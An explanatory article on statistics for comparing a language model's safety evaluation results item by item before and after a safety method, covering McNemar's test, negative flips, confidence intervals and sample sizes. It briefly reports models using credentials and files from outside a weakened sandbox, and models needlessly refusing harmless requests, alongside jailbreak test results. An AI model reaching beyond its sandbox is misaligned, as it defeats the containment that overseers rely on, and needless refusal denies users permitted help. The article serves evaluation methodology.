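# Comparing a model before and after a safety method, item by item

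## The same test items before and after a safety method

A safety evaluation of a language model is a set of test prompts and a procedure for grading the model's replies. Developers run one to measure how often a model gives harmful help, such as working malware or advice on hiding a crime, and run it again after changing something to make the model safer. Any such change is a safety method, such as further training, steering (altering the model's internal activations while it runs) or a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). The old model is the model without the safety method and the new model is the model with it, even if only the system prompt differs.

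Developers mostly publish the outcome as a pair of averages. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. But these models differ in many ways besides their safety training. Anthropic made a cleaner comparison in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the safety document released with the model, by testing the same model with and without a system prompt. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with the claude.ai website's system prompt, so the unsafe share fell from 5.33% to 0.47%.

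According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has pointed out that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. A better overall score doesn't show which responses became safer, how many did, or whether any became more dangerous. If both models answered the same prompts, the developer can check by comparing their responses to each one.

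### From one prompt to an unsafe rate

An item is one test prompt or task, given in identical form to both models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for an individual question or problem in an evaluation. Its guidance deals mainly with tests of capability, but the term also applies to safety tests.

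A language model can give different answers to the same item. It writes in small pieces of text (tokens). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero because of technical effects such as the way a provider processes requests in batches.

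Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to get tidier results, unless zero is the temperature of interest. In his example, a model answers a true-or-false question in one token. At temperature zero, it always gives the more probable answer. In a safety test of that form, an item that otherwise drew an unsafe answer 40% of the time would look completely safe, and an item at 60% would look completely unsafe.

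The alternative is to draw several outputs per item. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers had a model answer 50 harmful requests, written without any special attack wording, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests, although such requests seldom succeed when the model answers only once. Ten outputs per item is more common. For its Claude Opus 5 system card (2026), Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each.

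A judge then grades each output as safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a simple program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model with written criteria. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack and 0 if it does not. The same judge, with the same criteria, has to grade both models because the choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses and obtained success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%.

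An item's unsafe rate is the share of a model's outputs for that item that the judge grades unsafe. Three unsafe outputs out of ten give a rate of 0.3. The overall unsafe rate is the average over all items, which jailbreak papers usually report as the attack success rate.

### The per-item difference

Write oᵢ for the old model's unsafe rate on item i and nᵢ for the new model's. The per-item difference is

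dᵢ = oᵢ − nᵢ

so a positive value is an improvement. An item that goes from 0.9 to 0.1 has a difference of +0.8, and one that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 has a difference of −0.8. (Studies of accuracy, where a high score is good, often subtract the other way round.)

Over N items, the mean of these differences is

(d₁ + … + d_N)/N = (o₁ + … + o_N)/N − (n₁ + … + n_N)/N

The right-hand side is the old overall unsafe rate minus the new one, so the average change that developers already publish equals the mean of the per-item differences. Miller uses the same identity for scores on questions of any kind. The usual summary isn't wrong, but it reduces N differences to one number, while a paired comparison works with the whole list.

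If each model gives only one output per item, every unsafe rate is 0 or 1 and the difference can only be +1, 0 or −1. An item at +1 is fixed, meaning that the old model's output was unsafe and the new model's is safe. An item at −1 is newly failing, also called a negative flip in the wider literature on model updates. Churn is the share of items that changed in either direction. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses the counts of fixed and newly failing items.

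An evaluator who has kept only the averages cannot compare the models item by item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a paired design as running two systems on the same experimental units, and requires the experiment to preserve the per-item differences from the start. In practice, the evaluator needs to store an identifier, both models' outputs and the judge's grades for every item.

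### One average change, three patterns

Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 200 harmful prompts before and after applying a safety method, and the overall unsafe rate falls from 20% to 14%. The sum of the 200 prompts' unsafe rates falls from 40 (200 × 0.20) to 28 (200 × 0.14), a net drop of 12, but very different combinations of changes on individual prompts could produce that drop.

| Pattern | Prompts that improve | Prompts that get worse | Sum of differences | Average change |
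|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even gain | 200, by 0.06 each | none | 200 × 0.06 = 12 | 0.06 |
| Concentrated gain | 15, by 0.8 each | none | 15 × 0.8 = 12 | 0.06 |
| Mixed result | 30, by 0.8 each | 15, by 0.8 each | 24 − 12 = 12 | 0.06 |

A six-point drop in the average unsafe rate can include large changes in both directions on individual prompts. Suppose the unsafe rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on 30 prompts, rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on 15, and stays the same on the other 155, whose rates add up to 11.5. The total across all 200 prompts is then 27 + 1.5 + 11.5 = 40 before the method and 3 + 13.5 + 11.5 = 28 after it, so the average falls from 20% to 14%.

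In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) lists the same possibilities for a two-point gain in accuracy between versions of a model and points out that they imply different things about what the update accomplished. These differences have practical consequences for safety.

If the gain is even across prompts, the method has a weak effect on all of them. Suppose every prompt's chance of producing an unsafe output fell from 0.20 to 0.14. The developer has no special group of prompts to study, and the obvious next step is to apply the same method more strongly. The gain also gives less protection than it seems to against a persistent user. If a user sends the same prompt ten times and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe output falls only from 89% to 78%.

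When the gain is concentrated in 15 of the 200 prompts, it makes sense to read those 15, because they may share a topic, a language or a trick of phrasing that the method happens to block. The method did nothing for the other 185, so the overall gain depends on how many prompts of the kind it affects are in the test set. With 30 of them among the 200, the gain would have been 12 points, and with none it would have been zero.

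The mixed result should worry a developer most. The new model handles 30 prompts that the old model failed, but it fails 15 that the old model handled well. Anyone who mainly makes requests like those 15 would get a worse model. The developer needs to know what those 15 prompts have in common and how serious the harm is before deciding whether to release the new model.

Developers report results that resemble these patterns, though usually by topic and not by single prompt. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model refused 93.75% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, up from 81.70% for Claude Opus 4.8. The gains were concentrated in tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 are closer to the mixed result. Anthropic rated the model as broadly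 comparable to Opus 5 on the standard safety evaluations, but in long conversations Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A breakdown by topic is useful, but each topic's score is still an average, so gains and losses can cancel within a topic just as they can across the whole test.

Cacioli compared two small models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, item by item, though on accuracy rather than safety. He ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on both models at temperature 0.7. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. After he excluded the questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, 952 remained. Of these, 34% improved and 28% got worse by more than his threshold for measurement error. A small overall gain can therefore hide a mix of improvements and declines. The study covers only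 one pair of small models on one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common mixed results are among safety methods.

The two averages do limit the losses, because the rises across all prompts cannot add up to more than the new model's total of unsafe rates, which is 28 in the example. When the new rate is very low, so is the limit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. If both models faced the same scenarios, those that only Mythos 5.2 failed can make up at most 3.1% of the set. The limit is much higher in the running example, where 14% of outputs are still unsafe.

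The number of outputs the developer draws per prompt also limits what the list can show. Ten outputs per prompt give rates in steps of 0.1, so the even gain of 0.06 is too small to register on any one prompt. With only one output per prompt, the list can be misleading. If every prompt's failure rate really fell from 0.20 to 0.14, random variation between runs would produce on average about 34 fixed items and 22 newly failing ones, although no prompt had become more dangerous.

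### Contrast pairs and preference comparisons

Researchers also call other designs "paired," and two of them are easy to confuse with the before-and-after comparison of one prompt on two models.

A contrast pair puts two similar prompts to one model. Anthropic's even-handedness test, for example, sends a model requests that represent opposing political perspectives and checks whether it treats them alike. The prompts can also differ in language. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) matched each questionnaire item in Chinese with the same item in English, for the same model and the same repeat, and subtracted one score from the other. The result measures the model's sensitivity to language and involves no safety method, although the subtraction resembles the per-item difference and the paper applied McNemar-type tests to some of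 the results. A contrast pair can also serve as one item in a comparison between models. When Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on even-handedness, it treated each pair of opposing prompts as a single item for both models.

In a preference comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, turns these choices into Elo scores, a rating system also used in chess. Judges can often rank two answers more consistently than they can score either one alone. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a framework for training models through such comparisons, reports a 4.5-fold reduction in noise. But a preference doesn't show how safe either answer is. If the old model gives complete instructions for a poison and the new model gives them with one step missing, the new model wins the comparison, but the judge may well grade both answers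 unsafe, which makes the per-item difference zero. The new model could therefore win many comparisons without any fall in the unsafe rate.

### Why pairing is easier with models than with patients

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparisons of attack success rates to a clinical trial. In their invented example, 40% of patients on standard care survive for three years, against 65% of patients on a new treatment. Each patient receives only one of the two, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Without those pairs, the survival rates are consistent with the treatment saving 25% of patients and harming none, but also with it saving 60% and killing 35% who would have lived on standard care.

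A developer can send the same prompt to the old model and the new one, in either order and as often as the budget allows. If every output starts in a fresh conversation, as in Cacioli's experiment, no answer influences the next. By contrast, when doctors treat a patient in one period and withhold the treatment in a later one, the illness may have changed in the meantime and the earlier treatment may still be having an effect.

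The comparison requires the old model in its original form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A developer who wants to compare results item by item therefore saves a copy of the old model and runs both models on the same prompts, instead of taking the old results from an earlier document.

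## Counting which items changed

If each model gives one output per item, four counts describe the whole comparison. The table below labels each count with a letter and uses N for the number of items.

| | New model safe | New model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | a | c (newly failing) | a + c |
| Old model unsafe | b (fixed) | d | b + d |
| Total | a + b | c + d | N |

The old model's unsafe rate is (b + d)/N and the new model's is (c + d)/N. The items in d count towards both rates and cancel in the subtraction, so the average change is (b − c)/N. Two published averages therefore show how far b exceeds c but not how large either count is, so they don't determine churn, which is (b + c)/N.

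In the earlier example, the unsafe rate on 200 harmful prompts fell from 20% to 14%. With one output per prompt, that is a drop from 40 unsafe outputs to 28, so b − c = 12. Here are two of the ways that could happen.

| Case | Safe both times | Fixed (b) | Newly failing (c) | Unsafe both times | Average change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 160 | 12 | 0 | 28 | 6 points | 6% |
| 26–14 | 146 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 6 points | 20% |

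In the 12–0 case, no output went from safe to unsafe. In the 26–14 case, 14 of the new model's 28 unsafe outputs are on prompts that the old model handled safely.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a six-point gain could be luck. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that the standard error formula for two independent groups doesn't fit two percentages that come from the same group (recounted in Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*).

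McNemar's test checks the data against a null hypothesis, the assumption that an item whose result changes is equally likely to change in either direction. The number of changed items is m = b + c, where b counts the fixed items and c counts the newly failing ones. If items change independently of one another, b follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability one half, like the number of heads in m fair coin tosses. The chance of exactly k fixed items is then C(m, k)/2ᵐ, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of m. The calculation leaves out items with the same result for both models because they have no effect on b − c.

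The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one if the null hypothesis is true. When b is larger than c,

p = 2 × [C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ

The factor of 2 adds the equally uneven splits in the other direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

In the 12–0 case, only one of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of tosses has all twelve items fixed, so the two-sided p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. In the 26–14 case, the same formula gives about 0.08. The average change is six points in both cases, but it is strong evidence of an improvement in the first and weak evidence in the second, because when 40 items change, a surplus of 12 in one direction happens fairly often by chance.

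There is also a version that needs no sum. A binomial count with m trials and probability one half has mean m/2 and standard deviation √m/2. The observed b lies (b − c)/2 above that mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives (b − c)/√(b + c), and squaring this gives McNemar's original formula:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

When many items change, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p below 0.05. The 12–0 case gives 144/12 = 12, and the 26–14 case gives 144/40 = 3.6. For 3.6 the approximate p is 0.058, which is too low compared with the exact 0.081. A common correction subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring. In the 26–14 case, this gives 121/40, or about 3.0, and a p of 0.082. The Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact formula when fewer than 25 items changed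 and the corrected chi-squared formula otherwise.

If the developer had ignored the pairing and compared 20% with 14% as if they came from two separate sets of 200 prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.11 in both cases. The developer would have missed the clear improvement in the 12–0 case. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use item-by-item testing to catch small losses in accuracy after quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. One quantized version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.79 percentage points less accurate than the original across several datasets, and their test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

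They used a one-sided test, which counts only splits in one direction, because they were looking only for deterioration. In the 26–14 case, a one-sided test for improvement would halve the p-value to 0.04, below the usual threshold. A developer using a one-sided test has to choose the direction before seeing the results. A two-sided test is usually better for a safety method, since a one-sided test for improvement can't detect whether the method made the model worse.

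Small counts limit what any version of the test can detect. If no item newly fails, five fixed items give p = 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a developer needs at least six changed items to reach 0.05. Safety evaluations of models that already refuse most harmful requests often have fewer. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested a harness, a layer of safety instructions and filters around a chat model, on 150 items. When they added the harness to GPT-5.3-Codex, the unsafe rate on attack prompts rose from 8.0% to 13.3%, with 4 items fixed and 10 newly failing. The exact test gives p = 0.18. With 14 changed items, a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so the result doesn't show that the harness did no harm. Khan and colleagues point out that the rise appeared on every benchmark of harmful requests.

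Running many tests makes false positives more likely. In a later round with six models, Khan and colleagues ran eighteen paired tests without correcting for the number of tests, and two gave p-values below 0.05. If the harness had no effect on any model, we would still expect up to about one of the eighteen to fall below 0.05 by chance.

### Large changes that cancel

The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is no net change. Suppose a safety method fixes 40 of 200 prompts and makes 40 others fail. The chi-squared value is 0²/80 = 0 and the exact p-value is 1, even though 40% of the results changed. A second method that fixed one prompt and made one other fail would also have a p-value of 1. A report with only the average change and the p-value would describe both methods in the same way, so the developer has to publish the counts b and c separately.

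The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect either. If twelve items are fixed and none newly fail, the p-value is 0.0005 whether the test has 200 prompts or 20,000, but the average change is 6 points with 200 prompts and 0.06 points with 20,000. Items that are unlikely to change make a test more expensive to run without helping to detect a difference, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them. They cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the items that change. Removing such items is riskier in a safety test, because the prompts that seem least likely to change include those the old model firmly refuses, and a developer would particularly want to know if the new model began to comply with one of them.

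*SafeStart* (2026) examines a way to save computation by running fewer of a model's specialised components (its "experts") for each token. Using 472 harmful requests, the researchers separately counted the prompts whose response turned from safe to harmful and those whose response turned from harmful to safe, then applied the exact McNemar test to the two counts. Human annotators, who didn't know which version had produced a response, also labelled 587 responses. For two of the models under one jailbreak technique, these included both responses to every prompt on which the judge's label had changed. The annotators agreed with each other on 97.3% of the items. Changed items are usually a small part of the test, so reading all of them takes little work, and a grading error in one of them alters b or c directly.

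The result also depends on which failures are counted. Khan and colleagues report that, on a set of 290 new items, their harness fixed 10 items for GPT-5.3-Codex and broke 3 (p = 0.09). The set included 75 harmless requests, and the published rates imply that refusals of these fell from 10 to 4, while unsafe outputs fell only from 5 to 4. Six of the net seven improvements were therefore harmless requests that the model stopped refusing. Fewer needless refusals are a real benefit, but they should be reported in a separate table.

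### Testing graded or repeated scores

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no result for each item, but many evaluations record more than that, because the judge grades harm on a scale or the developer draws several outputs per item. In their first experiments, Khan and colleagues ran one of their models three times and took the majority grade for each item. Under majority grading, an item that goes from three unsafe outputs out of three to two counts as unchanged.

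The sign-flip permutation test uses the size of each item's difference as well as its sign. If the safety method had no effect, a difference of +0.3 between an item's old and new scores would have been just as likely to be −0.3. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Suppose six prompts have differences of +0.5, +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 1.4. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs. The sum is 1.4 or more in three of them (all signs positive, or all positive except one of the two 0.1s) and −1.4 or less in three more, so p = 6/64, or about 0.09. Chandrahas's library tries every combination for up to 12 items and draws random combinations for larger tests. If every difference is +1, 0 or −1, the sign-flip test gives the same p-value as the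 exact McNemar test, because under the null hypothesis of both tests, each changed item is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the size of each difference with its rank. The evaluator leaves out differences of zero, ranks the rest from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the improvements and the losses separately. If neither direction dominates, the two sums should be similar. Using ranks reduces the influence of a few extreme items, which helps when the scoring scale is uneven and a step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5.

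Ranking can hide a large increase in unsafe outputs, though. Suppose the unsafe rate falls by 0.1 on each of seven prompts but rises from 0 to 0.9 on an eighth. The decreases total only 0.7, so the average unsafe rate has risen. The seven improvements share ranks 1 to 7, giving a rank sum of 28, while the loss has rank 8. The Wilcoxon test therefore favours an improvement, but not significantly, even though the new model is worse on average. The sign-flip test is the safer default for unsafe rates because it tests the average change itself.

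Both tests need one difference per item. If each model produces ten outputs on each of 200 prompts, that gives 200 differences, and treating the outputs as 2,000 independent pairs would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Gains and losses can also cancel in these tests, as in McNemar's, so a high p-value doesn't rule out large changes on individual items.

### Negative flips

The practice of counting newly failing items comes from research on updating image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a user whose photo software improves on average after an update but mislabels pictures that the old version got right. The paper calls each such picture a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that are negative flips. A positive flip is a picture that only the new version gets right.

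Yan and colleagues also showed that many individual predictions can change while accuracy stays the same. They compared two copies of one classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random values at the start of training. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. With equal accuracy, the differences must split evenly, so replacing one copy with the other would bring new errors, called negative flips, on about 5.2% of images and no gain in accuracy. Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on images that the old one got right. This cut the negative flip rate between two trainings of a smaller classifier from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

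*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in language models fine-tuned for particular tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. The negative flip rate, the share of questions that went from right to wrong, was 10.27%, so about 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right. The researchers reduced negative flips by about 40% with a small trained add-on that drew on both the old and the new model.

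They also extended the idea to tasks without a right answer, such as summarising a conversation. They count an item as a negative flip if its score drops at all, and measure the average size of the drops separately. In the same update, the average summary score rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. Many of those drops may be tiny, so the flip rate is hard to interpret here without their average size.

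Developers usually accept a compressed language model if its accuracy stays close to the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods and found that accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. For the model Yi-6b, 8-bit compression did not change accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 3.62% of the answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

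This balance is surprising because, with four options, a random change would seem far more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues found that models give right answers with a larger lead over the second-best option, so the small errors from compression overturn them less often. When the researchers compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. By their figures, about half of the changed wrong answers became right, so gains and losses were nearly equal.

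They argue that developers should report flips alongside accuracy because a compressed model is supposed to behave like the original. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model, and that a flip count without a statistical test doesn't establish any loss of quality. The objection is fair, though their own test detects only a net loss, so it would pass a model whose gains and losses cancel. Compression should ideally cause no flips, but a safety method has to change some results to be useful, and the developer wants those changes to be corrections.

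Researchers have since used negative flips to study updates much closer to safety methods. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), these updates include preference alignment, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. The paper applies the measure to a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer, and limits how many previously correct answers the model may lose by learning this.

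### Two definitions of the negative flip rate

Papers divide the number of negative flips by different totals. Yan et al. and Echterhoff et al. divide by all items, which is c/N in the notation of the table above. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old model got right, which is c/(a + c).

In the 26–14 case, the choice of denominator hardly matters. The 14 newly failing prompts are 7% of all 200 and 8.75% of the 160 that the old model handled safely. But if the 200 prompts were difficult jailbreaks and the old model was safe on only 40, 14 newly failing prompts would still be 7% of the total but 35% of the prompts that could newly fail. The rate over all prompts wouldn't show that the old model's few successes were fragile.

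By the same arithmetic, the Llama update on HellaSwag has a negative flip rate of 10.27% over all questions and about 14.1% over those that Llama 1 answered correctly. Before comparing rates from two papers, a reader has to check which total each one used.

Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative rate, which compares the observed number of flips with the number expected if the two models failed independently. In the 26–14 case, the old model is safe on 80% of prompts and the new one is unsafe on 14%, so if failures were independent, 0.80 × 0.14 = 11.2% of prompts would newly fail. The observed 7% is about five eighths of that.

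The smaller total can make percentages unstable. On one coding benchmark, the old model in each pair that Sheng and Lu compared had solved only 43 to 125 problems, of which 10 to 17 were negative flips. It helps to print the counts next to the rate, as *RAGFlip* (2026) does in a study of search systems that supply a language model with passages. When the researchers replaced a keyword search with a newer system, 143 questions lost the relevant passages that the old search had found, and 24 of those went from a right answer to a wrong one. That is 16.8% of the 143, but only 0.37% of the 6,484 questions for which the old search had found relevant passages.

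### Items missing from one model's results

All of these counts require both models to have a grade for every item. In practice, some grades are missing because servers fail, outputs hit a length limit or content filters block requests. If the evaluator then averages the remaining grades for each model, the two averages cover different items.

Khan and colleagues automatically rejected any update to their harness that raised the unsafe rate on a set of test items. One update had a single unsafe output, the same number as the previous version, but a platform error had lost one of its results. Its unsafe rate was therefore 1 of 89 (1.12%), compared with 1 of 90 (1.11%) for the previous version, and the rule rejected it. The researchers then changed the rule to compare only items scored under both versions, and the update passed. It had reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%.

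Missing results can also make the new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the old model gives unsafe outputs on 40 of 200 prompts and the new model behaves identically, but a server error loses the new model's outputs for 10 of those 40. The new model's unsafe rate is then 30 out of 190, or 15.8%, about four points below the old model's 20%. If the evaluator drops the same 10 prompts from the old model's results, both models have 30 unsafe outputs out of 190 and the difference disappears.

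Dropping an item from both models makes the comparison fair for the remaining items, but it doesn't show how the new model would have behaved on the dropped ones. The evaluator should report how many items were lost and check whether they have something in common, such as very long outputs. The evaluator also has to decide how to count blocked requests. A content filter on the platform blocked 21 requests to GPT-5.3-Codex without the harness and 19 with it, and Khan and colleagues counted these as refusals. This reflects what a user of the platform would experience, but it credits the model with refusals that came from a filter another provider might not have.

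## How precise the average change is

A developer who measures a six-point fall in the unsafe rate on 200 prompts usually wants to know how the safety method affects other prompts too. A different 200 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller therefore treats the test items as a random sample from a very large population of possible items. The average change on the sample is an estimate of the average change across that population, and the standard error is the typical size of the error in that estimate.

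An estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average change. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that an average of many independent items approximately follows.

### Where pairing reduces the uncertainty

For a paired comparison, Miller computes the standard error (SE) from the list of per-item differences:

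SE = √(Var(d)/N), where Var(d) = [(d₁ − d̄)² + … + (d_N − d̄)²]/(N − 1)

Here d̄ is the average change, so Var(d) measures how widely the items' differences vary around it.

If the two models had answered separate sets of N items, the sampling errors of the two averages would be independent and their variances would add up to (Var(o) + Var(n))/N, where o and n are the old and new models' scores. When both models answer the same items, the variance of the difference has another term:

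Var(o − n) = Var(o) + Var(n) − 2Cov(o, n)

The covariance, Cov(o, n), is positive if the old and new models tend to fail the same prompts. A sample that happens to contain many difficult prompts then raises both unsafe rates, and much of the rise cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If both models' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance of the average change by a fraction equal to the correlation.

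Miller gives an example in which each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5. He reports that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This appears to be a slip. The covariance is 1/24, so pairing cuts the variance by one half, to 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

Pairing doesn't remove all the randomness, because each model also samples its outputs at random, independently of the other. How much pairing reduces the standard error therefore varies widely in practice. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used the same 100 questions to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and its paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

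Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from the two averages alone, so Miller encourages developers to publish it, along with the correlation between the two models' scores.

### Why churn widens the interval

With one output per item, the squared difference is 1 for every changed item and 0 for the rest, so the average of the squares is the churn. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average (dividing by N instead of N − 1, which hardly matters here):

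Var(d) = (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²

In words, this is churn minus the square of the average change. The table applies it to the two 200-prompt cases from the previous section.

| Comparison | Churn | Covariance | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 fixed, 0 newly failing | 6% | 0.112 | 1.7 points | 2.7 to 9.3 points |
| 26 fixed, 14 newly failing | 20% | 0.042 | 3.1 points | −0.1 to 12.1 points |
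| Either case, ignoring the pairing | – | – | 3.7 points | −1.3 to 13.3 points |

The gain is six points in every row, but only the first interval excludes zero. The two models share 28 failures in the first case and 14 in the second, so the covariance between their scores is smaller in the second case and pairing reduces the standard error less.

Each changed prompt moves the net gain up or down by one. A new sample of 200 prompts would contain a somewhat different number of each kind of change, and these numbers vary more when changes are common. The net gain of 12 prompts would typically vary from sample to sample by about 3 in the first case and about 6 in the second.

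### How many prompts a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Developers commonly aim for 80%. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and one output per item, Miller's formula for the number of items is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ²

where δ is the change that the developer wants to detect and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. The bracket comes to about 7.85 when squared.

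To detect a change of 6 points, a developer needs about 123 prompts if churn is 6% (7.85 × 0.0564/0.0036) and about 428 if it is 20% (7.85 × 0.1964/0.0036). An unpaired comparison would need about 611 prompts for each model. Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect, about 1,740 for a 3-point change with churn still at 20%.

The figure of 123 prompts is slightly too low because it relies on the normal approximation. When no prompts newly fail, the exact McNemar test needs at least six fixed prompts to reach significance. If the method fixes 6% of prompts, a sample of 123 will have about seven fixed prompts on average, but fewer than six about a quarter of the time, so the test's power is closer to 75%.

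Miller recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, using a variance of 1/9. With the corrected variance of 1/12, the same calculation gives about 730.

The developer also has to guess the churn before running the test. Earlier comparisons of similar models are the best guide. Without them, the developer can use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's average score. For an old model with an unsafe rate of 20%, the variance would be 0.16, and detecting a 6-point change would take about 350 prompts. But Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and testing a safety method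 that changes only a few responses would take fewer prompts.

### Prompts built from the same request

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but many safety tests contain groups of related prompts. A test designer might take one request, such as instructions for making a poison, and wrap it in a role-play, a translation task and a fake research proposal. If the safety method teaches the model to recognise the request, its responses to all the versions may become safe together. The versions then provide little more evidence than one prompt would.

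*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 user requests that its creators built from 60 originals. For this reason, they report clustered standard errors, which treat each original and its variants as one group. Miller's clustered formula for a paired comparison is equivalent to

SE = √(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_C²)/N

where C is the number of groups and S₁ is the sum of dᵢ − d̄ over the items in the first group, S₂ the sum over the second, and so on. Within a group whose items change together, the deviations have the same sign and build up before the squaring, so the standard error grows.

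Suppose the 200 prompts consist of 20 harmful requests, each in ten wrappings, and the safety method fixes 12 prompts and breaks none. If the 12 are six wrappings of each of two requests, S is 6 − 10 × 0.06 = 5.4 for those two groups and −0.6 for the other 18. The standard error is then √(2 × 5.4² + 18 × 0.6²)/200, or 4.0 points instead of 1.7, and the 95% interval includes zero. The evidence is weaker than it looked because the whole improvement comes from two requests. A sign-flip test that treats each request as a single item gives p = 0.5.

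Miller measured how clustering affects the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for single-model scores. The effect can be smaller for differences between models because subtraction removes difficulty that both models share.

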